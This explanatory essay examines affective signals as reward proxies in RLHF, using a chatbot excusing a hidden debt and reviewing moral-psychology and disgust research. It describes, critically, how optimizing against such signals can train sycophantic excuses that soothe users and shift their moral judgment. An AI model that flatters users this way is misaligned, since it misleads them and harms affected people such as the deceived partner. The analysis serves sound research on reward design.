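# Affective Signals as Proxies for Moral Evaluation in Reward Modeling

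## What is an affective reward signal?

An affective reward signal is a number, computed from a person's emotion or the emotional tone of a text, that developers use as a reward when they train an AI system. "Affect" is psychologists' general term for feelings, including moods and emotions. The number may come from a heart that a user taps under a chatbot's answer, a program that scores how cheerful a passage sounds, or a second AI model that simulates a user and outputs a mood. Such signals are attractive because people produce them constantly and with little effort. But how people feel about a chatbot's answer is distinct from its moral quality.

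A chatbot user has run up a debt, hidden it from a partner for months, and feels awful. The user tells the chatbot the story and asks whether hiding the debt was all right. In an excusing reply, the chatbot only comforts the user, saying that anybody under that much pressure would have kept quiet, that the user was only protecting the partner from worry, and that there is nothing to feel guilty about. In a candid reply, the chatbot also comforts the user, acknowledging that shame makes people hide debts and that the user is plainly suffering. But it adds that hiding the debt was wrong, because the partner has been making plans about money without knowing the truth, and it suggests a way to tell the partner. This example assumes that the candid reply's moral verdict is right.

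Which reply scores higher depends on whose feelings supply the score. The examples here are guesses. A minute after reading, the user would probably feel better about the excusing reply, though the same user might favor the candid one after a confession that went well. The partner, on finding the conversation, would probably dislike the excuse. A rater, someone a developer pays to compare replies, has no stake in this debt, but personal history and fatigue may still affect the rating. One whose own spouse lied about money may bristle at the excuse, while another, tired after hours of distressing material, may prefer the gentler text. The score can also come from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text as measured by a word list or a classifier. Words like "wrong" and "shame" lower that score, so the excusing reply probably wins here too. Adding a few warm phrases to the candid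 reply may reverse the order without changing what either reply tells the user about the debt.

### Feelings about the act and feelings from elsewhere

*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes integral affect, which comes from considering the thing being judged, from incidental affect, which comes from something else, such as the weather or a lingering mood. When a rater judges the hiding of the debt, guilt about the hidden debt is integral affect, while the rater's tiredness is incidental.

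People often consult their feelings when they evaluate something, but they do not reliably distinguish feelings caused by that thing from moods with another cause. In one experiment that Västfjäll and colleagues review, finding a coin in a copying machine changed people's ratings of their own well-being. When experimenters drew attention to the real cause of a mood, such as a rainy day, the mood no longer affected people's judgments.

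Relief is trickier. The user who reads the excusing reply feels better because of the reply, so the relief is integral to a judgment of the reply. But it is not a reaction to the concealment, which the reply did not change. Treating the relief as evidence that the concealment was acceptable repeats the copying-machine mistake.

### From choices to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

Chatbots owe much of their manner to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first obtain a language model that can follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score well. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The human raters usually pick between two responses to the same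 prompt rather than give scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that picking is often much easier than writing an ideal answer.

To get from picks to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is then

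$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over the raters' picks. The loss for each pick is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is large when the rejected response has the higher score. If 73 raters in 100 pick the excusing reply, a well-fitted model will score it about one point above the candid one. The fit is the same whether they picked it for its verdict, for its tone or because they were tired.

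Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding ten to every score changes none of them, so the scale has no natural zero and no threshold at which a response becomes acceptable. This is a problem for moral evaluation, because a reward model of this kind can rank two bad excuses, but its scores alone cannot show that both are bad.

The language model under training is, mathematically, a policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Training raises its expected reward and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the policy it started as, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the aim is to find

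$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one, averaged over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree. The penalty exists because reward models are imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy free to drift may exploit their weaknesses without getting any better. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective", meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

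The constant $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure, or how hard training pushes the policy toward high-reward responses. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results so they sum to one. For example, suppose a policy can give only the two replies about the debt, and at first it gives the excusing one 20% of the time. If that reply's reward is one point higher, $\beta = 1$ raises its share to about 40%, and $\beta = 3$ raises it to about 83%.

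### Whose affect, and how a developer captures it

Affective signals differ in whose affect they draw on and in the means of capture.

| Whose affect | Means of capture | In the debt case |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Reaction button, sentiment of the next message, simulated user, face or body sensor | Relief or discomfort on reading the reply |
| A rater's | Choice between two replies | Sympathy, irritation or fatigue during the comparison |
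| An affected third party's | That person's own report, or a simulation of that person | The partner's hurt on learning of the debt and the advice |
| Nobody's: the tone of the text | Word list or sentiment classifier | The balance of warm and harsh words |

The simplest way to collect an affective signal is with a button. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a response with a heart. Because each response is labeled as either having a heart or not, the model can be trained without pairs of responses to compare. The paper also lists thumbs, the sentiment of the user's next message and a return visit the next day as signals, though a return visit is barely affective.

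Developers can use a simulated user instead of a trained reward model. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025), a language model plays a person in conversation, and its mood, on a scale from 0 to 100, becomes the reward. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses only the valence of the simulated user's next emotion (whether it is pleasant or unpleasant), converted to +1, 0 or −1. *EmoLLM* (2026) includes a reward for the net improvement in the user's predicted emotional state over a whole dialogue. The timing of the score could matter a good deal in the debt case. A score taken at the very next turn penalizes the candid reply for any hurt it causes, while a score over the full conversation leaves time for the hurt to pass. All of these designs score only the user's emotion. The partner appears only in the user's account, and scoring the partner's emotion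 would require a second simulation with its own facts and point of view.

Sensors could provide an affective signal that people don't have to report themselves. For *Learning via social awareness* (2018), researchers built a web app that showed people a neural network's sketches and filmed their faces. The app converted their expressions into intensities of emotions such as amusement, contentment and sadness, measured relative to each person's average facial expression. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) maps facial features to reward values without any explicit feedback.

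Work with brain recordings is at an earlier stage. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used scalp electrodes to record ten people while they rated images as satisfying or not. After the researchers discarded trials with inconsistent ratings, their best classifier recovered the rating about 81% of the time. The system uses this estimate to decide whether to redraw an image, but does not retrain the image generator on it. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, tried to apply a classifier of "agreement" to conversation. It beat chance on its calibration task for both participants, but its output fluctuated so continuously during dialogue that they did not evaluate it statistically. The classifier's "agreement" label also meant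 that a cursor had jumped toward its target, which is different from moral approval.

Preference data usually record which reply a rater picked, but not how the rater felt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) adds the rater's state to the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater in state $s$ prefers $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1 \mid s) - r(x,y_2 \mid s))$, and the reward model fits the average over all the states in the data. Random variation around a stable preference averages out as labels accumulate, but a persistent bias does not. Suppose that rested raters pick a candid reply over an excusing one 60% of the time, strained raters do so 40% of the time, and strained raters make four-fifths of the comparisons. The candid reply then wins only 44% of the comparisons, so the excusing reply gets the higher score, and collecting more labels from the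 same mix of raters won't change that. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but nobody has yet shown that strain shifts preferences in this way.

Raters may also be answering different questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and those two annotators could easily disagree about the hidden debt. The paper measured inconsistency more generally. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts. This figure does not isolate the effect of emotion, but it shows how much a harm label can depend on who supplies it.

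Text can have an emotional tone without anyone feeling an emotion. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses sentiment to study reward models, not as a reward. It measures sentiment with two word lists. Bing marks words as positive or negative, and AFINN-111 grades them from −5 to 5. Such scores can miss how a reply fits together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that a measured therapeutic response and one that immediately validates the person may both score as positive. Sarcasm can also invert the apparent sentiment without changing the wording.

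### Emotion expressed, felt and merited

Even after choosing the person, a designer must still decide which emotion the signal should measure. For *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) had crowdworkers rate about 10,000 English sentences for both the writer's emotion and the reader's. They illustrate the difference with a report that Italy has beaten France in a World Cup final. The journalist may write it quite neutrally, but Italian and French readers will not react neutrally. The reader in these ratings is hypothetical, since the instructions asked what an average reader would feel. Annotators for *EmoGenie* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated images, instead report the emotion that an image elicits in them. They receive worked examples so that they don't confuse it with the emotion on the face in the picture.

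Facial expressions are an unreliable guide to feeling. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* found moderately reliable and specific facial expressions for only three of the 13 kinds of emotion that actors portrayed: fear, happiness and surprise. A webcam reward therefore depends on inferring feelings from faces, even before any moral question arises.

The merited emotion is the one an act deserves, regardless of what anyone feels. Philosophers call such an emotion fitting, and Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, adds that it must be proportionate, so faint shame at something very shameful does not fit either. Both replies about the debt express warmth, but the user feels relief at the excusing one and perhaps a sting at the other. If the concealment was wrong, it merits some guilt, and the excusing reply soothes the user by talking them out of a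 feeling they have reason to have. If the user had instead been in despair over a trivial sum, comfort would have brought the feeling closer to what the act deserved. Merited guilt is tied to wrongness in a way that relief and warmth are not, but buttons, word lists and sensors register only emotions that somebody has or that a face or text displays.

### Before and after optimization

For any affective signal, we therefore need to ask whether it reliably gives morally worse conduct a lower score, and whether it still does so once training has optimized a policy against it.

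The answers to the two questions can differ. Among a chatbot's ordinary replies, honest advice might well leave users feeling better than bad advice does, if only because it more often solves their problem. But training shifts probability toward the highest-scoring replies, so if a few artful excuses outscore every honest reply, the policy will move toward the excuses even though the signal was a decent guide on average. Moral psychology bears mostly on the first question, because experimenters can measure a person's feeling and moral judgment together. Machine-learning research bears on both, but much of it measures approval, warmth or factual error, so applying it to moral conduct often requires a further inference.

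## Why might feelings carry information about wrongness?

A person's feelings can be a guide to wrongness only if they correlate with that person's moral judgments and those judgments are right often enough. Psychologists have argued mostly about the first condition. They studied people rather than reward signals, so any prediction about an affective proxy is an inference from their theories.

### Does feeling come before judgment?

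*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that feelings are closely tied to moral judgment. In its social intuitionist model, most moral judgments are intuitions, which appear suddenly, include a good or bad feeling, and come without any awareness of having reasoned toward them. Reasoning usually starts later, when somebody asks for a justification, and the person then argues like a lawyer defending a client. Haidt's evidence includes interviews with Americans and Brazilians about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People's answers about whether watching an act would bother them predicted their condemnation better than their answers about whether it did any harm.

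If Haidt is right, people's immediate feelings should predict their verdicts well, perhaps better than their stated reasons would. Accurate prediction would not show that the verdicts are correct. Haidt offers his model as a description of how people judge, and he cites research in which following moral intuitions led to poor or even disastrous public policy.

The social half of the model offers less support for training a chatbot on feelings. People tend to agree with people they like. In one experiment that Haidt reviews, participants who expected to discuss an issue with a partner shifted their stated attitudes toward the partner's known views before the conversation began. If users treat chatbots the same way, someone who has hidden a debt and likes the chatbot will move toward its view of what they did, and a pleasant feeling afterward will partly reflect that liking.

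Some philosophers tie feeling to moral judgment more closely still. Jesse Prinz holds that to judge lying wrong is to have a lasting disposition to feel guilt when one lies and anger when others do. For Shaun Nichols, a moral judgment combines a rule against an act with an emotional response to acts of that kind. He found that people can treat a breach of etiquette like a moral wrong when it also provokes a strong emotion. Both views are forms of sentimentalism, but they suggest different measurements. Prinz's view suggests tracking the disposition over time, since someone who feels calm now may still be prone to guilt. On Nichols's view, a feeling without a rule against the act is not a moral judgment. Many people are upset by watching surgery but see nothing wrong with it, and a score for valence alone would confuse their distress with moral disapproval.

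The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore developed a more modest account, called affect-as-information, in which people treat how they feel about a thing as evidence about it. This would explain the effects of rain and found coins, and it suggests that feelings count most when a person has little other evidence.

Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, report results that partly fit the idea that feelings carry information about wrongness. They gave young adults either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that dampens bodily arousal, and asked them to judge everyday wrongs such as lying and bizarre ones such as sex with a corpse. How harmful an act seemed predicted moral judgment in both kinds of case. How disgusting it seemed mattered especially in the bizarre cases, and the drug changed the weight of disgustingness only in those cases.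 The results cast more doubt on body sensors than on questionnaires, because people's ratings of how an act struck them predicted their moral judgments, while dampening bodily arousal had no direct effect on those judgments.

Rationalists such as Joshua May and Bryce Huebner reply that emotion mostly follows judgment. Someone angry about the hidden debt must already think that the partner was deceived, and the anger will probably fade if they learn that the partner knew all along. Huebner and two coauthors concluded in 2009 that the evidence did not show emotions producing moral intuitions. *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (Strohminger, 2017) explains why such evidence is hard to get. A brain scan that shows emotion during a moral judgment cannot establish that the emotion shaped the judgment, since the emotion may be a by-product or come afterward.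 Even an experiment in which an unrelated mood shifts moral verdicts would prove little about how people normally reach them, just as sad people doing worse on a math exam would not show that mathematics requires emotion. The same limit applies to the disgust experiments, whose results have also been hard to reproduce.

A feeling that reliably followed moral judgment could still be a good proxy for it, even if the feeling played no part in causing the judgment, just as a thermometer reading can indicate a fever without causing it.

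### Four causal claims

The disagreement is over four claims about the role of affect in moral judgment. These claims have different consequences when a chatbot's reply soothes someone's guilt.

| Claim | Meaning | After a reply soothes the guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Affect constitutes judgment | A disposition to disapproving feeling is what judging an act wrong consists in | If the change lasts, the person no longer judges the act wrong |
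| Affect causes judgment | The feeling comes first and produces the verdict | The person is likelier to call the act acceptable |
| Affect amplifies judgment | The feeling makes a wrong seem worse, without making it a wrong | The person still calls the act wrong, but less serious |
| Affect accompanies judgment | The judgment produces the feeling, or something else produces both | The verdict stays where it was |

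Any of the four explanations is enough for measurement. A developer who only wants to estimate which of a chatbot's ordinary replies people would condemn needs feeling and judgment to be correlated, whatever the reason.

A policy trained on an affective signal learns whatever raises the score. If affect merely accompanies moral judgment, the policy can learn warm phrases that lift a user's mood while the user still thinks that hiding a debt was wrong. The score then no longer reflects the judgment, but the developer can discover this by asking the user for a verdict. If affect causes or constitutes judgment, the verdict changes along with the score. The signal still accurately records what the user thinks, so asking the user doesn't reveal the problem. The theories that make feeling the best measure of moral judgment therefore also make it the most dangerous training target, because a policy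 that learns to change the feeling also corrupts the judgment that might have exposed it.

A feeling can serve as a proxy under optimization only if the wrongness of the conduct is the main thing that changes the feeling, and the policy has no easier way to change it. None of the four claims shows that these conditions hold.

### Feelings about acts and feelings about outcomes

Much of the evidence about which features of conduct move people's feelings comes from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers. Most people approve of flipping a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person. Far fewer approve of pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, although this would also kill one person to save five. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory attributes the difference to an automatic emotional response against pushing, which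 competes with slower, controlled reasoning that favors saving more lives. Consistent with this, giving people a second mental task slows their decisions to sacrifice the one person in footbridge-style cases but not in the others.

Cushman (2013) accepts the two processes but argues that "emotion versus reason" mislabels them. Someone who would push one man to his death to save five must care more about five lives than about one, and caring is affective. Recoiling from the push also takes a good deal of information processing, because the response depends on whether the agent used bodily force and whether the death was a means to the rescue. Cushman proposes that one process assigns value to actions and the other to outcomes. Greene and Young (2020) likewise treat systems that represent the value of actions and outcomes as central to moral thinking.

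In one experiment Cushman describes, people performed pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar harmless movements. They expected no injury, so the aversion seems to be a response to the action itself. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used a questionnaire to separate aversion to actions from aversion to outcomes. Participants rated how upset they would be by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, a violent act that harms no one, or by seeing a football player break a leg, an injury they did not cause. Distress at the actions strongly predicted opposition to sacrificing one person to save several, even when the two tasks were two years apart, while distress at the outcomes predicted it weakly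 or not at all.

A single number for valence mixes these reactions together and may miss some wrongs almost entirely. People generally judge it worse to harm someone actively than to let the harm happen, and Cushman explains this by arguing that action-based aversion needs an action to trigger it. Someone can hide a debt from a partner largely by saying nothing, so a rater may feel less aversion to months of silence than to one spoken lie, even if the partner loses just as much.

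Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, suggests why people might also overlook side effects. People weigh an option by imagining a tree of consequences, and they may reflexively cut off a branch when they meet something horrible on it. When a diverted trolley kills a man on the side track, cutting off his death leaves the rescue of five others in place, so flipping the switch looks better than it is. When the switch instead drops a man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path, his death saves the five, so cutting it off removes the rescue too. This would explain why people condemn the trapdoor more, though Crockett only proposes the mechanism and doesn't test it. If people do the same with everyday harms, they could easily overlook the partner's hurt, which is a side effect of the user's wish to avoid shame.

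### How people could learn to feel bad about wrongdoing

Feelings about actions have to come from somewhere. Cushman and Crockett trace them to reinforcement learning, the same family of methods that developers use to train chatbots. A "model-based" learner builds a picture of what leads to what, and chooses by imagining outcomes. A "model-free" learner stores only a value for each action in each situation and revises it after every experience:

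$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward or punishment that followed, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that the learner corrects. In Cushman's example, a learner values an action at 1.3, receives 2.0 and raises the value to 1.5, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.29. The learner can also treat reaching a valued action as a reward, so the steps leading to it gain value too.

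After enough repetitions, the value stays close to the average feedback, but the learner has no record of what the feedback was for. Psychologists have demonstrated this by training a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then taking it away from the lever and feeding it until it loses interest in eating. Under some conditions, the rat starts pressing the lever again when they return it, even though it no longer wants the food.

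Crockett argues that harmful actions come to feel bad because children who hit or push get punished, see their victims' distress, and hear warnings from adults. People can gradually retrain this response by imagining an action's consequences. Crockett also describes a reflex, separate from both kinds of learning, that makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant.

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2014) disputes the view that moral intuitions are crude push-button reactions, citing research on the affective system as a flexible learning system. One of his illustrations is a defense attorney who has the evidence on her side but senses that she is losing the jury. The feeling comes from years of experience and is worth heeding even before she can explain it. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins.

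In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) extends the argument to other people's interests. People who simulate what others undergo can come to approve or disapprove of conduct according to its effects on everyone, and can even outgrow their community's norms. Railton also lists marks of a moral point of view, including impartiality, consistency and concern for the harm or benefit of all those affected. If a user feels relieved after reading an excuse for hiding a debt from their partner, that relief is not impartial and takes no account of the partner. It would be much more reasonable to call a bystander's reaction moral if the bystander had imagined both people's positions.

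In his reply, *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) grants that learned intuitions can be smart, but argues that a learner needs good data, meaning a representative set of cases, and a good trainer, meaning feedback that matches what we value. Any affective signal can be tested against these two requirements, which follow from the formula. If a feeling about an act approximates the average feedback on similar past acts, it will mislead when the new case differs from the old ones or when the feedback left out something important.

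The footbridge is Greene's example of bad data. Pushing people off high places nearly always ends badly, so people have learned to recoil from it, but in this hypothetical case it produces the best result. Philosophers who think the man has a right not to be pushed will deny that the recoil is a mistake. Greene's example of bad training is an imaginary rat whose favorite food contains a slow, undetectable poison. Every meal tastes good, so the rat never learns from experience to stop eating it.

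Even a perfectly efficient learner can end up with a clear or a bad conscience about concealment, depending on how often people get caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of successfully hiding a debt is worth +1 to the person hiding it, because the home stays quiet, and that a month in which the debt is discovered is worth −10, because of the scene that follows. If discovery happens in one month out of twenty, the average feedback is (19 − 10)/20, or +0.45, and concealment comes to feel mildly good. If it happens in half the months, the average is −4.5. The partner may be worse off in every one of those months, but the learner receives no signal of this until the debt is discovered.

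Greene concludes that moral feelings work fairly well for ordinary temptations within a group, such as lying, stealing and breaking promises, where people have had plenty of feedback. They work much worse in disputes between groups, because each group rewards its members for sharing its reactions. Greene says that when intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong, though this holds only when the sides are equally large. A reward model fitted to a pool of raters would learn the larger group's judgments even if they were wrong.

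Greene also rewrites the story of the attorney. In this version, the prosecutor has the attorney's skill, with an even finer feel for the jury, and he sends an innocent man to prison by stirring up the jurors' racial fears. An affective reward would train a similar skill into a policy, which would learn what moves an audience with no guarantee of moving it in the right direction. Training also makes the data worse, because people learned their reactions to advice from friends, relatives and colleagues, few of whom had practiced on thousands of listeners to find the most soothing excuse. A rater's sense that a reply "feels right" may be quite well tuned for advice from those people but badly tuned for advice from a policy that has practiced this way.

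Greene insists that he and Railton do not fundamentally disagree, and Railton acknowledges that impoverished or biased experience will produce biased responses. They differ over how often that happens. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and others, places the burden of proof on the optimists. It argues that philosophers who rely on a learning system's outputs must give reasons to trust them in the case at hand, even if the system is sophisticated. Developers who train on raters' feelings would seem to have the same obligation.

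### Values as feelings attached to concepts

A developer could try to capture more than momentary affective reactions. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starts from reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which arrives now, and value, the reward a learner can expect from a situation onward. Sotala suggests that the brain stores value partly as a pleasant or unpleasant tone attached to concepts, and that human values are concepts with this "context-sensitive affective gloss". The tone spreads much as value does in a learning algorithm, so someone who was assaulted on a certain street may come to fear the thought of walking there.

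An AI system built on this idea would map a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to predict what the person would endorse. For the user with the hidden debt, the map might include both a strong dislike of deceiving a partner and the fear of shame. If the user taps a heart after a reply that excuses hiding the debt, that records only the relief. The system would also check its own plans against the map. Sotala considers letting it nudge people toward values that are easier to satisfy, but only if their existing values permit this. A policy rewarded for good feelings has a similar incentive to nudge people, but no check on whether their values permit it.

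Sotala acknowledges gaps in the framework. People can want things without liking them, as in a compulsion, and treating liking as what matters is a conjecture. The framework does not yet fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as somebody who hides a debt for months and feels awful about it may well be doing. It is also not specific enough to yield new predictions. Because these values grow out of past rewards, Greene's requirement of good data and a good trainer applies to them too.

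### The feeling an act deserves

Even if a developer could read people's feelings perfectly, those feelings might not be the right ones to have. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that an emotion can fit its object or fail to. Fear fits what is dangerous, and envy fits a rival's enviable success.

D'Arms and Jacobson also warn against judging whether an emotion fits its object by asking whether it would be good to feel it. A cruel joke can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh at it, and a friend's prize can be enviable even if a decent person would not envy it. Someone who infers from the wrongness of laughing that the joke isn't funny commits what they call the moralistic fallacy.

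In the excusing reply, the chatbot makes a closely related mistake. It tells the user that there is nothing to feel guilty about because the user is suffering and it would be kind to relieve the guilt. But that is no evidence that the guilt is undeserved. A friend can say "don't torture yourself tonight" without claiming that the concealment was fine.

A reward based on actual feelings therefore differs from one based on merited feelings, even when both use the same emotion. Suppose that, on a guilt scale from 0 to 10, hiding the debt merits a 6. The excusing reply leaves the user at 1, the candid reply at 5, and a furious lecture at 9. A reward for less guilt ranks the excuse first, the candid reply second and the lecture last. A reward for closeness to the merited level, $-|g-m|$, where $g$ is the guilt felt and $m$ the guilt merited, gives the excuse −5, the candid reply −1 and the lecture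 −3, so the candid reply ranks first and the excuse last.

The problem is how to set $m$. Averaging more people's guilt only improves the estimate of how much guilt people feel. To set $m$ at 6, someone has to decide how wrong it was to hide the debt, which is the judgment the affective signal was supposed to replace.

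## Does induced disgust make people judge acts as more wrong?

Someone judging how wrong it was to hide a debt may be tired, hungry or sitting next to a smelly bin. Psychologists have tested whether such things change moral judgments, mostly by using disgust. In a typical experiment, they disgust some participants with something unrelated to the acts being judged, then compare how wrong each group says the acts are.

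In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain why disgust is suited to testing whether emotion affects moral judgment. People usually get angry because they think somebody has done wrong, so an experimenter who makes participants angry has usually already prompted a moral judgment. Disgust doesn't require one, since people can be disgusted by something like rotting meat when nobody has done wrong.

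*On disgust and moral judgment* (Pizarro, Inbar and Helion, 2010) distinguishes three claims: that seeing a wrong causes disgust, that disgust makes a wrong seem worse, and that disgust makes an innocent act seem wrong. An unrelated bad smell could bias moral labels only if the second or third claim is true.

### Hypnosis, bad smells and a bitter drink

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized 64 highly suggestible people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word ("take" for half of the groups, "often" for the others) and to forget the instruction. The participants then read six short stories, including ones about a bribed congressman, a shoplifter and a man who ate his dead dog, and rated each act's wrongness from 0 to 100. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one using "take" and the other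 "often", and each person read three stories with their trigger word and three without it. Among the 45 people who did forget the instruction, wrongness ratings averaged 73.9 with the trigger word and 64.7 without it.

The effect varied a lot between stories. The trigger raised the wrongness rating for sex between second cousins from 43 to 68, but the rating for eating the dog stayed at about 65. People already found the dog story so disgusting that hypnosis could add little.

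In a second experiment, with 63 people included in the analysis, the gap was smaller. Wrongness ratings averaged 73.4 with the trigger and 69.6 without it, and the difference was statistically significant on only one of two tests. The trigger did not significantly change people's opinions on side issues, such as whether they approved of shopping malls. Wheatley and Haidt also added a story in which nobody does anything wrong. In it, Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Participants' ratings of how wrong his behavior was averaged 2.7 without the trigger and 14.0 with it. Some participants invented reasons to suspect him, and one wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something."

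Philosophers and psychologists have often cited Dan's story as proof that disgust alone can make people condemn an innocent act. In *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, May (2014) replies that 14 out of 100 is close to "not at all morally wrong". He calculates from an earlier draft of the article that only about a fifth of the group rated Dan above 15. He also notes that the trigger made a statistically significant difference to only two of the six stories in the first experiment and one of the seven in the second.

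The psychologist Simone Schnall, with Haidt and two others, tried more ordinary sources of disgust in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). In one experiment, people judged acts while smelling a novelty "fart spray". In the other three, they sat at a sticky desk with old food on it, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. The smell made participants' judgments harsher generally. On a seven-point scale, where lower numbers meant stronger condemnation, the average was 3.75 without the spray, 3.15 with a mild stink and 3.18 with a strong one. In the other three experiments, disgust made judgments harsher only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about noticing their own bodily states, such as a dry throat or hunger contractions.

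Schnall's team also ran a pilot study in which people plunged an arm into a gooey substance, but it made no difference to their moral judgments. The team suggested that the goo was such an obvious source of disgust that people discounted the feeling, as the affect-as-information account would predict. Landy and Goodwin object that the same reasoning could explain away any negative result unless someone specifies how much disgust is too much.

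*A Bad Taste in the Mouth* (Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, 2011) reported the largest effect. Participants drank a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water and rated Wheatley and Haidt's six original stories. The 15 who drank the tonic judged much more harshly than the 21 who drank water and the 18 who drank punch. The effect seemed stronger among political conservatives, though there were only 19 of them.

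### How large is an effect of 0.11?

To compare experiments that use different scales, psychologists divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the average. They call the result *d*:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{disgust}} - M_{\text{control}}}{s}.$$

The bitter drink had an effect size of *d* = 1.09 compared with water. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who drank it would judge acts more harshly than a random water drinker about 78% of the time. Landy and Goodwin calculated an overall *d* for each founding experiment, without separating out people who notice their bodily sensations.

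| Source of disgust | Reported in | People | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, first experiment | Wheatley and Haidt | 45 | 0.53 |
| Hypnosis, second experiment | Wheatley and Haidt | 63 | 0.25 |
| Smell | *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* | 120 | 0.75 |
| Dirty desk | *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* | 43 | 0.13 |
| Recalled experience | *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* | 69 | 0.04 |
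| Film scene | *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* | 133 | 0.27 |
| Bitter drink | *A Bad Taste in the Mouth* | 54 | 1.16 |

Landy and Goodwin then combined 50 studies, 31 published and 19 unpublished, and found an average *d* of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). An effect of that size would account for about 0.3% of the variation in moral judgments. A randomly chosen disgusted person would judge acts more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, disgust would raise wrongness ratings by about two points.

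For comparison, May describes an experiment that varied how easily people could read a story. Those who got a legible story after three hard-to-read ones rated its wrongness at 7.54 out of 10, while those who got a hard-to-read story after three legible ones rated it at 8.70. May suggests that disgust might affect moral judgment about as much as unexpected legibility does.

Even 0.11 may overstate the true effect. The published studies averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that journals were more likely to print positive results. Small experiments make this problem worse. With 15 people drinking tonic and 21 drinking water, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect were 0.11, any significant result from an experiment of that size would exaggerate it at least sixfold.

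If researchers published everything, small studies would scatter evenly around the true effect. Landy and Goodwin found too many small published studies with large effects, and used a method called trim-and-fill to estimate the missing studies with small or negative effects. Adding ten hypothetical studies lowered the estimate for the published literature from 0.17 to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10. The added studies are guesses, and small studies could also have larger effects because they induced stronger disgust. But the actual unpublished studies also averaged close to zero.

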